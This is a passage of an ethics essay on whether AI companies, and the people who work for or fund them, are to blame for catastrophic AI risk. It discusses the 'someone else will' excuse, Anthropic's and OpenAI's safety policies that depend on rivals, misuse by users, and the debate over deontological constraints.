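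Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does some good on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that one also has to imagine what its staff would do instead. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, sets a stricter test in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wants to help develop dangerous technology only "if there is truly no better way". A company could pass Carlsmith's test and fail this one if its staff could make people safer by working elsewhere.

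Judging each company only by the risk it adds can also imply that none has done anything wrong, even when the group endangers everyone. Suppose five companies together impose a 20% chance of killing everyone, but if any one of them stopped, the other four would fully replace it. Each company then adds nothing to the danger.

Häggström compares companies that use the excuse "someone else will" to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. He says the excuse may explain their behaviour without justifying it. He also describes how similar reasoning led to more companies. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. So the later companies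 are building it partly because their founders also thought others would.

Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. One company's restraint wouldn't change what they do, so he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally now, though he thinks a time may come when it should leave the race. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants the company to close immediately, but it gives the company no reason to oppose an enforced halt, which Carlsmith supports in principle.

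Companies have options besides racing and closing. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

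### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

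In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly says that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the change in requirements publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Neither company presents its policy as a moral constraint. A constraint on killing would still apply if other people started killing. By contrast, a company that relaxes its limit because its rivals have relaxed theirs is weighing outcomes, as a consequentialist or a moderate would. It is also moving a line it had drawn in advance, as the LessWrong essay predicts.

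Anthropic's current policy limits the excuse that others will build the same systems anyway. If the company relies on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August 2026 report's coverage of both the absolute risk and the added risk. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which is consistent because the excuse doesn't apply to a company without rivals.

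### People who misuse the system

A developer might also argue that its users are responsible for what they do with its model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone used it to build an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to plan how to take over the world. If a more capable version succeeded, the person who gave it the task would be a murderer, but the developer might still share the blame.

Unlike the arms dealer who supplies a dictator, the developer can't tell which customer will be the murderer. But it can foresee what kind of harm its product makes possible and take steps to prevent it, which the shopper whose drive changes who will be born can't do. In its policy, Anthropic accepts some responsibility for such harm. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that users, including people who steal the model, won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

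The word "significantly" raises the question of added risk again. A shop that sells kitchen knives can be sure that someone will stab a person with one, but it adds little risk because knives are available everywhere. A company that sells the first system able to guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus creates a new danger. A moderate could reasonably give deaths from misuse a lower weight than deaths that the system causes on its own, but even with a weight of 1, the developer could not ignore them.

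### Supporting the least reckless company

A related question is whether individuals violate a constraint by working for an AI company or giving it money. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) discusses a dispute among people worried about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible company win the race, while others want to pause or ban the research. Some of those who want a pause suspect that helping any AI company crosses a "deontological bar", his term for a constraint. Some of those who work with the companies suspect the same of mass political campaigns, which can attract dishonest or violent people.

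Scott Alexander first considers the rule that people should act as if everyone would follow their example. This explains why nobody should assassinate elected leaders, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did so. He then considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. That would allow Ukraine to keep its army, but it would also allow him to spread mild misinformation on his blog for a good cause, because plenty of people online already do.

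His final proposal is that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down in a way that leaves them cooperating while their enemies defect. This rule allows Ukraine to keep its army, because its enemies will certainly keep theirs. It doesn't allow him to spread misinformation, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and doesn't doom him to lose. He admits that he can't say how badly a person must be losing for the exception to apply.

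He then considers the norm against supporting AI companies and finds it already widely broken, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. But he notices that the same reasoning would permit taking a job as a concentration camp guard in order to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. He thinks refusing that job would require acting as if everyone would follow the rule, but acting that way would also require Ukraine to disarm. He leaves this unresolved and concludes that neither those who support the companies nor those who campaign against them are currently violating a deontological constraint.

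The guard is a counterexample to the rule about norms that generally work, but perhaps not to the final proposal. Someone who refuses the guard's job doesn't lose to an enemy as a result, just as an honest blogger doesn't, so the final proposal may forbid taking the job. It is less clear whether the proposal permits supporting an AI company. The supporter could say that if careful people hold back, a reckless company will win and may kill them along with everyone else. For that to resemble Ukraine's position, supporting the careful company must actually reduce the danger; it isn't enough that the norm has broken down.

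The guard also differs from the company's supporter because brutality is part of the guard's job, whereas the company only risks doing harm. The prisoners might still prefer the milder guard, so a constraint based only on what each victim can object to seems to permit taking the job. Anyone sure that taking it is wrong must think that a constraint also concerns what a person takes part in. Carlsmith also leaves the deontological question open, though he has a fairly strong intuition that some people are right to work on safety at AI companies, even ones that may do more harm than good.

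*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Scott Alexander, argues that supporting a company can violate a deontological bar only if the supporter believes the company is likely to cause great harm. On this view, critics who think a supporter is wrong about the danger should say so instead of accusing them of breaking a rule.

This view rewards carelessness, as does any view that makes permissibility depend on beliefs instead of evidence. The constraint would bind a company whose leaders believe AI could kill everyone, while a rival whose leaders have never taken the danger seriously would be free to go ahead.
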